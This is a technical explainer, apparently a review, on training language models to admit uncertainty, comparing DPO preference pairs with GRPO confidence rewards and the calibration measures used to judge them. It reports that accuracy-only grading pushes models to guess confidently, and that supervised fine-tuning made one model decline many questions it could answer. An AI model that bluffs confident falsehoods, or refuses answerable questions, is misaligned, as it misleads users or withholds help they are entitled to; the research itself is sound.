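# Teaching language models to admit uncertainty: fixed preference pairs compared with online confidence rewards

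## The two training methods and the measures used to judge them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then train it to answer questions in a second phase called post-training. Neither phase, as developers usually run it, does much to make the model stop when it has no answer. When asked for an obscure date, the model tends to produce one, and a false date reads just like a true one. Researchers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations.

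Hedges that models add unprompted are a poor warning of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often (64.0%), but 40.2% of unhedged answers were also wrong.

Developers therefore try to train models to admit uncertainty. They can teach a model to abstain, with a reply such as "I don't know", or to give the chance that its answer is right as a number, called its stated confidence. There are two main training methods. In the first, the developer samples the model's answers once, marks each question as known or unknown, and builds a fixed set of preference pairs. Each pair contains a preferred and a rejected reply to the same question. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimization (DPO). In the second, the model keeps answering questions throughout training, and each new reply earns a reward based on whether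 it was right, wrong or an abstention, or on how well its stated confidence matched the outcome. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

### The incentive to guess

Ordinary training does not produce abstention by itself, because common ways of grading answers reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, consider a grader that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher even when *p* is 0.01. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one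 gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty.

Their figures for two OpenAI models show how far this can distort a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it made nearly four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini in the prompt that abstaining would earn nothing, its correct answers rose by 5.8 points to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose by 55.9 points to 76.7%.

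The usual fix is to penalize wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention scores 0, then a guess with probability *p* of being correct scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), so guessing is worthwhile above a 50% chance of being correct when the penalty is 1, above 75% when it is 3, and above 90% when it is 9.

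Like an exam, a training reward scores answers, but it also changes the model, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a reward for correctness alone gives a lucky guess the same score as a known answer, and an abstention the same score as a false answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a reward of plus one for a right answer and minus one for everything else, and its abstentions quickly fell to almost zero.

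### One question through DPO

Suppose a developer asks a model eight times who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1934. The model gives the correct answer, Luigi Pirandello, twice and otherwise names someone else, most often Thomas Mann. (These numbers are invented.) Its success rate on the question is 2/8, or 0.25. If the developer sets the threshold at one half, the question gets the self-knowledge label "unknown", and the developer writes a pair in which "I don't know" is the preferred reply and "Thomas Mann" is the rejected one. If the model had named Pirandello seven times out of eight, the label would be "known", and the pair would have "Luigi Pirandello" as the preferred reply and "I don't know" as the rejected one.

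DPO then minimizes this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question, $y_w$ the preferred reply (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights θ, assigns to reply *y*. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The gain *g*(*y*) is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of reply *y*, and it is negative if that probability has fallen. The logarithms are natural. The function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that the developer sets. A larger β keeps the model closer to the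 reference.

At the start the two models are identical, both gains are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, shows that a training step then raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. This update has a large weight while the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, and the weight shrinks as the ranking improves. Each pair concerns one question, but the step changes parameters that the model uses for every question. The developer hopes that thousands of pairs will teach a habit that carries over to questions outside the set.

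However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it can fall even when the preferred reply becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model starts with probability 0.02 on "I don't know" and 0.30 on "Thomas Mann". The loss falls to about 0.54 if training moves these probabilities to 0.20 and 0.10, and to exactly the same value if training moves them to 0.01 and 0.005, because in both cases the preferred reply has gained a factor of 30 on the rejected one. But in the second case the model abstains half as often as before, and the lost probability has gone to replies outside the pair, which may include "Pirandello" and "Eugene O'Neill".

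Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-word replies. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a more practical test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the effect to pairs whose replies have similar internal representations in the model. Answer-or-abstain pairs may suffer less, because "I don't know" and the name of a novelist are probably less alike than "No" and "Never", but this is a guess based on their theory, since their experiments did not cover such pairs.

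*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, in the ideal case, a DPO step raises a reply's probability when the reply's true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the current model. Real training uses a finite set of pairs, which weakens this guarantee. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also corresponds to a second optimisation problem, in which the penalty for moving away from the reference model covers only the replies in the dataset. The best solutions to that problem leave each of those replies, including the preferred ones, with at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability, provided that some reply outside the dataset would receive at least as much reward. Practitioners should therefore log the preferred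 reply's probability during training as well as the loss.

### The same question through GRPO

GRPO needs no pair and no label. The current model answers the Nobel question several times, and a verifier, which is a program or a second model that decides whether an answer is correct, checks each reply (a rollout) against the known answer. Each rollout earns a reward. One simple choice is the ternary reward of plus one for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and minus one for a wrong answer. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages:

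$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

*G* is the number of rollouts for the question, $r_i$ is the reward of rollout number *i*, and mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ measures how far a rollout did better or worse than its siblings. With four rollouts the sum looks like this, first under a reward that knows only right and wrong and then under the ternary one:

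| Rollout | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luigi Pirandello | +1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| I don't know | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Thomas Mann | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Eugene O'Neill | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The update raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Under the right-or-wrong reward, "I don't know" becomes less likely, as do the two wrong names. Under the ternary reward, it becomes slightly more likely. An abstention gains probability exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, because the group's mean ternary reward is then below zero. If O'Neill were replaced with a second Pirandello, the abstention's advantage would be −0.30. Comparing answers within the group serves the same purpose as the self-knowledge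 label, but the comparison is repeated each time the question comes up.

To keep each update small, GRPO computes the ratio of each token's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that wrote the rollout, and removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a narrow band around 1. Most versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to save memory, and used 64 rollouts per question. The older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how good a reply should be, while GRPO uses the group average instead.

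Training for stated confidence uses the same setup, but each rollout includes a confidence as well as an answer, such as "Luigi Pirandello, confidence 0.3". The reward depends partly on how far that number is from the verifier's score for the answer.

GRPO can reinforce only responses that the model generates. If none of the rollouts abstains, GRPO doesn't directly make abstaining more likely, even on a question the model can't answer. With DPO, a developer can write "I don't know" into the preference pairs by hand. GRPO also gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout earns the same reward, because every advantage is zero.

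### Offline, semi-online and online training

The training formula and the age of the replies are separate choices, although this section has so far paired DPO with old replies and GRPO with new ones. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the age of the replies with one number, *s*, which is how many updates the training makes before it copies the current weights into the model that generates the replies. Offline training never copies them, so *s* is infinite and all replies come from the model as it was before training. Online training has *s* = 1 and draws each batch from the current model. Semi-online training uses values in between, and they tried 5, 10 and 100.

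DPO works at any of these settings because a developer can sample new replies, form new pairs from them and continue training. On mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues found that offline DPO did clearly worse than semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO, which all performed similarly. A comparison that runs DPO offline and GRPO online changes both the algorithm and whether training is online, and either change could explain the result.

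### Abstention, stated confidence and token probability

When a model answers "I don't know", the user learns that its confidence fell below some threshold, but not whether its best guess had a 45% chance of being right or a 2% chance. The user also cannot change the threshold, because it was fixed in training. If the model states its confidence instead, users can choose their own threshold. A pub-quiz player can act on an answer at 0.3, while a pharmacist can ignore everything under 0.95.

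For models that abstain, stating in the prompt how much errors are penalised partly avoids this problem. When Kalai and colleagues tried it in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a model that never answered would have beaten them.

Stated confidence differs from the probability that the model assigns to its own answer tokens. That probability, written π in the DPO loss, is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens. For "Luigi Pirandello", it is the chance that the model writes exactly that string. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Pirandello" and "It was Luigi Pirandello", therefore split the probability between them. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, distort it further.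 The chain of thought usually already contains the chosen name, so the answer tokens copy it with near certainty. Damani and colleagues give this as the reason why answer-token probabilities were inflated in their tests.

The confidence a model states, such as "0.3", is a string of tokens it generates. Nothing in the model's construction ties that number to an internal probability, and only training can make it track how often the model is right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that stated confidence is practical because a user gets it from a single reply, without repeated sampling or access to the model's internals.

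### The measures, worked on ten replies

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives each answer one of three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |

Three measures suit a model that can abstain. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions, including those the model declines, that it answers correctly. The abstention rate is the percentage it declines. The truthfulness score, in the default form that Wei and colleagues use, is the percentage answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, with abstentions worth zero. On the SimpleQA figures above, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini scores −56.2, although o4-mini has the higher accuracy.

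If the model in the table answers everything, its accuracy is 50% and its truthfulness score is 0. If a user discards every answer with confidence below 0.5, accuracy falls to 40%, the abstention rate rises to 40%, and the truthfulness score rises to +20. One of the four discarded answers was right, which is a small case of over-abstention. A stricter user who discards everything below 0.8 gets 30% accuracy, 60% abstention and the same score of +20. The two thresholds score the same, but they suit users with different needs. For a user who loses two points for a wrong answer and earns one for a right answer, the looser threshold nets zero over the ten questions (4 − 4) and the stricter one nets one point (3 − 2). A model trained only to abstain would have offered just one of these settings, so users could not have chosen between them.

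The other three measures judge the confidence numbers themselves. Calibration means agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of correct answers, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

The formula uses *N* answers sorted by confidence into *B* bins, commonly ten. For bin *b*, $n_b$ is the number of answers, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. The three gaps in the table are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Their weighted sum, which is better when lower, is 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.10.

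The Brier score averages $(c_j - z_j)^2$ over all answers, without binning them, where $c_j$ is the stated confidence of answer *j* and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and in the example the score is 0.212. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. For an answer with true chance *p* and stated confidence *c*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)², and only the second term depends on *c*. In the example, miscalibration accounts for 0.012 of the 0.212, and the rest comes from the mixture of right and wrong answers at each confidence level.

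AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. Each pair counts as one point if the right answer has higher confidence and half a point if they tie, so a total of 18.5 points gives an AUROC of 0.74. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives 0.5 on average. The spontaneous hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* reached 0.56.

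Now let the model attach 0.5 to all ten answers. Half of them are right, so its confidence matches its accuracy exactly:

| | Varied confidence | Constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.212 | 0.250 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.50 |

A model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence has a perfect ECE, but no confidence threshold can separate any of its answers from the others. Wang and colleagues therefore report AUROC alongside ECE. The Brier score penalizes this lack of separation, but only mildly. Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases to argue against treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the highest calibration error possible.

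The opposite failure occurs in practice. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, Damani and colleagues scored the answer-token probabilities of a model trained only for correctness. The probabilities ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method compared there, but they were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36. On mathematics problems, their AUROC was 0.52, only slightly better than chance.

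## Building and training on answer-or-abstain pairs

The offline method starts by testing which questions the model can already answer. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed a version that later researchers have adapted. They tested it on Llama-2-7b-chat, which is now several generations old, so their exact percentages matter less than how those percentages changed when they altered a step.

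### The procedure in order

Cheng and colleagues took their questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with reference answers. They used 78,899 questions for training, 8,763 for validation and a separate 11,313 for testing. They sampled ten answers to each question from the model, at temperature 1.0 so that the answers would vary. A program then marked each answer correct if it contained the reference answer. This crude check matches human grading about 90% of the time on TriviaQA.

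In most of the experiments, a question was labeled "known" only if all ten answers were right, a threshold of 1.0. Llama-2-7b-chat met this threshold on 45% of the test questions. The labels have to describe the model being trained, since labels from other models gave worse results.

The next step is a warm-up by supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given reply token by token. On half of the labelled questions, the model learns to give one of its own correct answers if the question is known and a fixed refusal sentence if it is not. The original model hardly ever declined to answer, so the warm-up makes the refusal a likely reply before DPO compares it with answers.

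The preference pairs come from the other half of the questions. The warmed-up model answers each question several times. As in the Nobel example, a correct answer is preferred over the refusal when the question is known, and the refusal is preferred over a wrong answer when it is unknown. The known and unknown labels still come from the original model, although the answers come from the warmed-up one.

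Cheng and colleagues then trained the model with DPO for a single pass over the pairs, with β at 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the warmed-up model as the frozen reference. They held back a tenth of the pairs and kept the checkpoint that did best on that tenth.

They scored the outcome with a "truthful rate", which is different from the truthfulness score defined earlier. The truthful rate is the percentage of questions that the model either answers correctly or, if they are labeled "unknown", declines to answer. Wrong answers score zero but are not penalized.

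| Method | Correct answers | Abstentions on unknown questions | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that invites "I don't know" | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| Warm-up, then DPO with a supervised term | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone made the model overly cautious, and it declined to answer 43% of the questions labelled known. DPO recovered the lost answers but gave up some correct abstentions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries of which the model knew the answers to only 25%, the truthful rate was 69.9% with supervised fine-tuning and 66.5% with DPO. Cheng and colleagues think this is because DPO encourages the model to answer more, which is less useful when it doesn't know most of the answers.

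### The supervised term

The loss in the last row of the table has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

*N* is the number of tokens in the preferred reply, $y_{w,t}$ is its *t*-th token, and α sets the weight of the supervised term. Cheng and colleagues added this term because a model trained with the DPO loss alone sometimes failed to write the refusal sentence properly.

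The fault fits the weakness described earlier, that the DPO loss can fall while both replies become less likely. The supervised term falls only when the preferred reply becomes more likely. In the earlier example, the DPO loss was 0.54 whether training moved "I don't know" from 0.02 up to 0.20 or down to 0.01. If the refusal is treated as a single token and α is 0.01, the two totals become 0.55 and 0.58, so training now favors the model that abstains more. The truthful rate responded to α as follows:

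| Threshold for "known" | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 72.4% | 72.1% | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| 1.0 | 66.1% | 77.9% | 76.7% | 75.6% | 75.7% |

At a threshold of 1.0, DPO without the supervised term did no better than a prompt, and adding a very small amount of the term raised the score by almost 12 points. At a threshold of 0.5, the model wrote the refusal correctly without the term, and adding it lowered the score by about two points. It therefore makes sense to check whether the model garbles the refusal before adding the term. Some of the 12-point gain may also come from the grading. The grading program counted an abstention only if the refusal sentence appeared in the reply, so it would have marked a garbled refusal as a wrong answer even if a human reader could understand it.

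*Divide-Then-Align* (2025), which trains models to answer from retrieved documents, reports a much larger effect. With its full method, the model abstained on 65.0% of the questions that called for abstention. Removing the supervised loss reduced this share to 3.5% and overall accuracy from 64.1% to 37.1%. Removing DPO but keeping the supervised loss raised the share to 78.6%, but only 43.1% of the abstentions were then justified, compared with 61.7% for the full method.

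Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the procedure to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They set the threshold at 0.7 and used DPO with no supervised term. After the warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter version answered 34.4% of the test questions correctly and correctly declined 32.7%. After DPO, it answered 51.9% correctly and correctly declined only 5.5%, so DPO undid most of the abstention the warm-up had taught. Adding an instruction and two worked examples to the prompt raised correct abstentions to only 17.8%.

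ORPO, a related method whose loss does include a supervised term, ended at 45.9% correct answers and 14.1% correct abstentions without those prompt aids. The supervised term probably doesn't fully explain this result. Unlike DPO, ORPO has no reference model, and about 60% of the questions were known, so most of the pairs favored answering over abstaining.

### The TruthRL recipe

Wei and colleagues also trained a DPO model to compare with their reinforcement learning, but they built the pairs differently. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and treated the question as unknown only if all of them were wrong.

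| | Cheng and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A question is known if | all 10 answers are right | at least 1 of 256 answers is right |
| Pair for a known question | correct answer preferred to abstention | correct answer preferred to wrong answer |
| Pair for an unknown question | abstention preferred to wrong answer | abstention preferred to wrong answer |

In the right-hand column, "I don't know" is never the rejected reply, so no pair ranks an answer above an abstention. DPO trains the model to abstain on unknown questions, but on known questions it only trains the model to favor correct answers over wrong ones. The model can learn when not to abstain only indirectly, from seeing known questions paired with answers.

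Wei and colleagues found that DPO made Llama 3.1 8B abstain less often, even though this training setup seemed likely to cause over-abstention. They tested the model on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and supplied web pages with each question. The model abstained on 7.7% of the questions before DPO and on 5.8% after it. The share of wrong answers barely changed, from 43.5% to 43.7%.

The rule for "unknown" is a likely cause. For the earlier question about the 1934 Nobel Prize, the model names Pirandello a quarter of the time. The ten-of-ten rule would almost certainly class this question as unknown, so "I don't know" would be preferred to "Thomas Mann". The 256-sample rule classes it as known, so "Luigi Pirandello" is preferred to "Thomas Mann", and the model is trained to answer a question it usually gets wrong. This may work if the model can learn to find the answer, as it perhaps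 often can when given web pages. But it gives the model no practice in abstaining, because this rule pairs "I don't know" only with questions the model almost never gets right.

Questions with two possible answers are worse still. On a question like "Which is larger, A or B?", a model that guesses at random will be right in some of its 256 attempts, so the question ends up in the known set. Wei and colleagues tested such comparison questions on a model trained on the same labels with supervised fine-tuning. It made more errors than the untrained model and abstained about half as often.

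### How noisy the labels are

A label based on a limited number of samples depends partly on chance. If the sampled answers to a question are independent and each is right with probability *p*, the ten-of-ten rule labels the question "unknown" with probability 1 − *p*¹⁰, and the 256-sample rule does so with probability (1 − *p*)²⁵⁶. The table also includes Song and colleagues' rule, which labels a question "known" if at least seven of ten answers are right.

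| True success rate | Chance of "unknown": 10 of 10 needed | 7 of 10 needed | 1 of 256 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 100% | about 100% | 77% |
| 1% | about 100% | about 100% | 8% |
| 10% | about 100% | about 100% | about 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 83% | about 0% |
| 70% | 97% | 35% | about 0% |
| 95% | 40% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 99% | 10% | about 0% | about 0% |

The ten-of-ten rule assigns the label "unknown" to 40% of the questions that the model gets right 95% of the time. The 256-sample rule errs in the other direction, assigning the label "known" to 92% of the questions that the model gets right 1% of the time.

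Whether these labels are mistakes depends on what "known" means. Each rule has an effective cut-off, the success rate at which both labels are equally likely. The cut-off is 93% for the ten-of-ten rule and 0.27% for the 256-sample rule. The break-even formula from the previous section, *L*/(1 + *L*), converts each cut-off into a penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer gains one point, the 93% cut-off suits a user who loses about 14 points for a wrong answer, and the 0.27% cut-off suits one who loses about 0.003 points, which is close to the grading scheme that rewards blind guessing.

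The truthfulness score that Wei and colleagues use as their main measure has a penalty of 1, which puts the break-even point at 50%. Their DPO labels therefore favored answering at a much lower chance of being correct than this score justifies. This mismatch may explain part of DPO's poor result, and is a reason not to generalize that result to all preference pairs.

Grading errors add to the problem, because a single error can mislabel a question under either rule. The ten-of-ten rule labels a question unknown if the verifier rejects one correct answer, and the 256-sample rule labels a question known if the verifier accepts one wrong answer. If a verifier accepted one wrong answer in a hundred, and its errors were independent, the 256-sample rule would label as known 92% of the questions that the model can never answer. Real verifiers tend to repeat an error on the same wording, so they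 would probably mislabel fewer questions.

If a rule requires every sampled answer to be right, drawing more samples only raises the cut-off. Requiring 256 right answers out of 256 would put the cut-off at a success rate of 99.7%. More samples help if the rule compares the success rate with a fixed fraction, because the estimate becomes more precise. For a true success rate of 0.75, the standard error of the estimate is 0.14 with ten samples and 0.05 with 64.

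A developer can also discard the doubtful questions. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) labels a question known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and it discards the rest. With ten samples, this rule removes a question with a 50% success rate about two-thirds of the time and almost never mislabels one with a 95% success rate. However, the model then sees few examples near the boundary, where deciding whether to answer is hardest.

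### Moving the threshold

Cheng and colleagues tried ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 with supervised fine-tuning. A higher threshold put more "unknown" labels into the training data. The trained model gave fewer correct answers and more correct abstentions, and its truthful rate went up. They conclude that raising the threshold makes a model more truthful but less helpful. For DPO they report only two thresholds, with a best truthful rate of 74.3% at 0.5 and 77.9% at 1.0.

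This is weaker evidence for high thresholds than it seems. A correct answer counts toward the truthful rate whatever the question's label, but an abstention counts only if the label is "unknown". Raising the threshold changes the labels of both the training and test questions, so the same replies can score higher under a higher threshold but never lower. A model that declined every question would have a truthful rate of 55% at a threshold of 1.0 and a lower one at 0.5. A fairer test would vary the training threshold but keep the scoring fixed, for example by subtracting one point for every wrong answer.

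The threshold also changes the proportion of known to unknown questions in the training data, which separately affects the trained model's behavior. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) kept the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share of known ones. As that share rose, the trained model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Two thresholds are therefore hard to compare unless the developer keeps this proportion constant.

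A developer who knows roughly how much harm a wrong answer does can start from the break-even formula instead of a search. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the break-even point is 0.75, so "at least eight right out of ten" is a sensible first rule.

### What a pair leaves out

A pair records only whether the model's success rate on a question met the threshold. Under the ten-of-ten rule, a question that the model gets right nine times out of ten and one that it never gets right both produce a pair that prefers the refusal to a wrong answer. The DPO loss doesn't give the second pair more weight for its lower success rate.

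Training on many questions does not restore the missing information. If a large group of questions with a 95% success rate all look alike to the model, the rule labels about 40% of them "unknown" and the rest "known". The model can do no better than a compromise between the two labels, and that compromise reflects the 40% labeled "unknown", although the model is wrong only 5% of the time.

DPO softens the effect of a bad label in one respect. When a question with a 95% success rate is mislabeled unknown, supervised fine-tuning makes the refusal the only target. The DPO pair for the same question prefers the refusal to one of the model's rare wrong answers. The correct answer is not in the pair, so the DPO loss does not directly penalize it. This may be one reason DPO declined fewer answerable questions than supervised fine-tuning did. Another reason is that DPO also trains on pairs that reject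 a refusal on known questions.

Cheng and colleagues also preserved the number of right answers out of ten in the training data. They built one dataset for each of the ten thresholds, merged them, and put an instruction before each question that gives a "confidence level" equal to 1.1 minus the threshold. A question with seven right answers then appears seven times with an answer as its target, for thresholds 0.1 to 0.7, and three times with the refusal. They added an eleventh dataset, with a confidence level of zero, in which every target is a refusal.

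Once the model has had supervised fine-tuning on the merged data, the user can set its level in the prompt. A low level makes the model cautious and a high level makes it bold. Across the thresholds compared, this single model had a higher truthful rate than models trained separately for each threshold. It is more useful than a model with one fixed threshold when an application's tolerance for error varies. However, the method uses no preference pairs.

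### Labels from the model's internal state

Sampling measures how often the model's answers are right. An and colleagues instead take their labels from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes internally at each token. They first let the model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions and grade the answers. They then train a probe, in this case a logistic regression, to predict from the hidden state at the last token of a question whether the model will answer it correctly. The probe draws a flat boundary through the space of hidden states, and the signed distance of a hidden state **x** from that boundary is

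$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}$$

where **w** and *b* are the weights and the offset that the probe has learned. A large positive distance means that the probe confidently predicts a correct answer, and a large negative distance means that it confidently predicts a wrong one.

An and colleagues compute this distance for the remaining training questions, keep only the quarter farthest from the boundary, and discard the rest, which they call the gray zone. They label the kept questions known if they fall on the positive side and unknown if they fall on the negative side. They then train the model with supervised fine-tuning, using the correct answer as the target for known questions and "I don't know" for unknown ones. They did not try DPO, although the same labels could be used to build preference pairs.

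Their main measure is a reliability score, which combines how well the trained model answers the questions that it originally got right with how well it abstains on the ones that it got wrong. For Qwen3-8B the scores were as follows:

| Source of the labels | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| One graded answer per question | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Ten graded answers, mixed results dropped | 76.2 | 60.0 |
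| Probe, no questions dropped | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Probe, nearest quarter kept | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Probe, farthest quarter kept | 77.6 | 61.6 |

When no questions are dropped, the probe's labels are not clearly better than graded answers. Most of the benefit comes from dropping doubtful questions. The filter in the second row keeps a question only if all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong, and it achieves nearly half the improvement without a probe. An and colleagues also tested a probe that uses the hidden state after the model writes its answer. It scored 75.6 and 60.0, no better than the ten-answer filter.

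Dropping too much data lowers the score. On TriviaQA, it fell to 68.1 when only the farthest 6.25% of questions remained, and to 75.4 when 75% remained.

The results were mixed when the model had to answer from a document that contained the answer. The probe that uses the question alone scored 61.8, below the 63.7 for grading one answer per question, and its share of correct answers was also lower, at 51.5% compared with 61.0%. The later probe did better, at 69.3. All of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and gave short answers. An and colleagues warn that their method can still make a model decline questions it used to answer correctly. The method also needs reference answers, because the probe learns from graded replies.

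### Pairs that train stated confidence

Preference pairs can also train a model to state its confidence. In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) ask a model to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter and a percentage, and look up the probability the model assigned to that letter. They can then build a preference pair without grading the answer. The rejected reply is the model's original, and the preferred reply is a copy with the percentage replaced by the letter's token probability. If the model writes "B, 95%" but gave B a probability of 0.62, the preferred reply is "B, 62%".

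They built 9,348 such pairs for each of three models and trained with IPO, a variant of the DPO loss that they chose to avoid overfitting. The table shows results averaged over four question sets. The gap is the average difference between stated confidence and token probability, in percentage points. The rank correlation shows whether the two rise and fall together.

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Rank correlation before | Rank correlation after |
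|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 | 5.0 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 | 48.9 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 | 44.0 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The method worked on Gemma and made the other two models worse. Even Gemma's improvement is doubtful, because most of its stated confidences and token probabilities were already between 90% and 100% before training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training partly worked by pushing them closer to 100%. After training, Mistral stated 40% to 50% confidence on most questions, while its token probabilities rose.

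Accuracy also changed, although the method does not aim to change it. Mistral's accuracy fell from 32.8% to 21.0% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while Llama's rose on all four sets. Zhang and colleagues note that some preferred replies contain wrong letters, which could reduce accuracy.

They do not explain why the two gaps widened. One possible cause is likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues traced to pairs whose replies have similar internal representations, and the two replies here differ only in a number. This is speculation, and the training did not use the standard DPO loss. A pair also ranks only two numbers, so training a model to prefer 62% to 95% does not teach it whether 40% would be better or worse than 70%.

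The bigger problem is that even perfect training would only make stated confidence equal token probability, which can itself be far too high, as Damani and colleagues found on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most useful where token probabilities are better calibrated than stated confidence. But they measure only how well the two agree, not whether either matches how often the answers are right.

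The success rate from repeated sampling would be a more natural target because it depends on correctness. For the Nobel question, "Thomas Mann, 25%" would be the preferred reply and "Thomas Mann, 90%" the rejected one. The preferred reply would then include the success rate, which an answer-or-abstain label omits.

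## Choosing a reward for answers, abstentions and stated confidence

Online training has no "known" and "unknown" labels, so the reward values determine how sure the model must be before it answers, even if the developer never works out that threshold.

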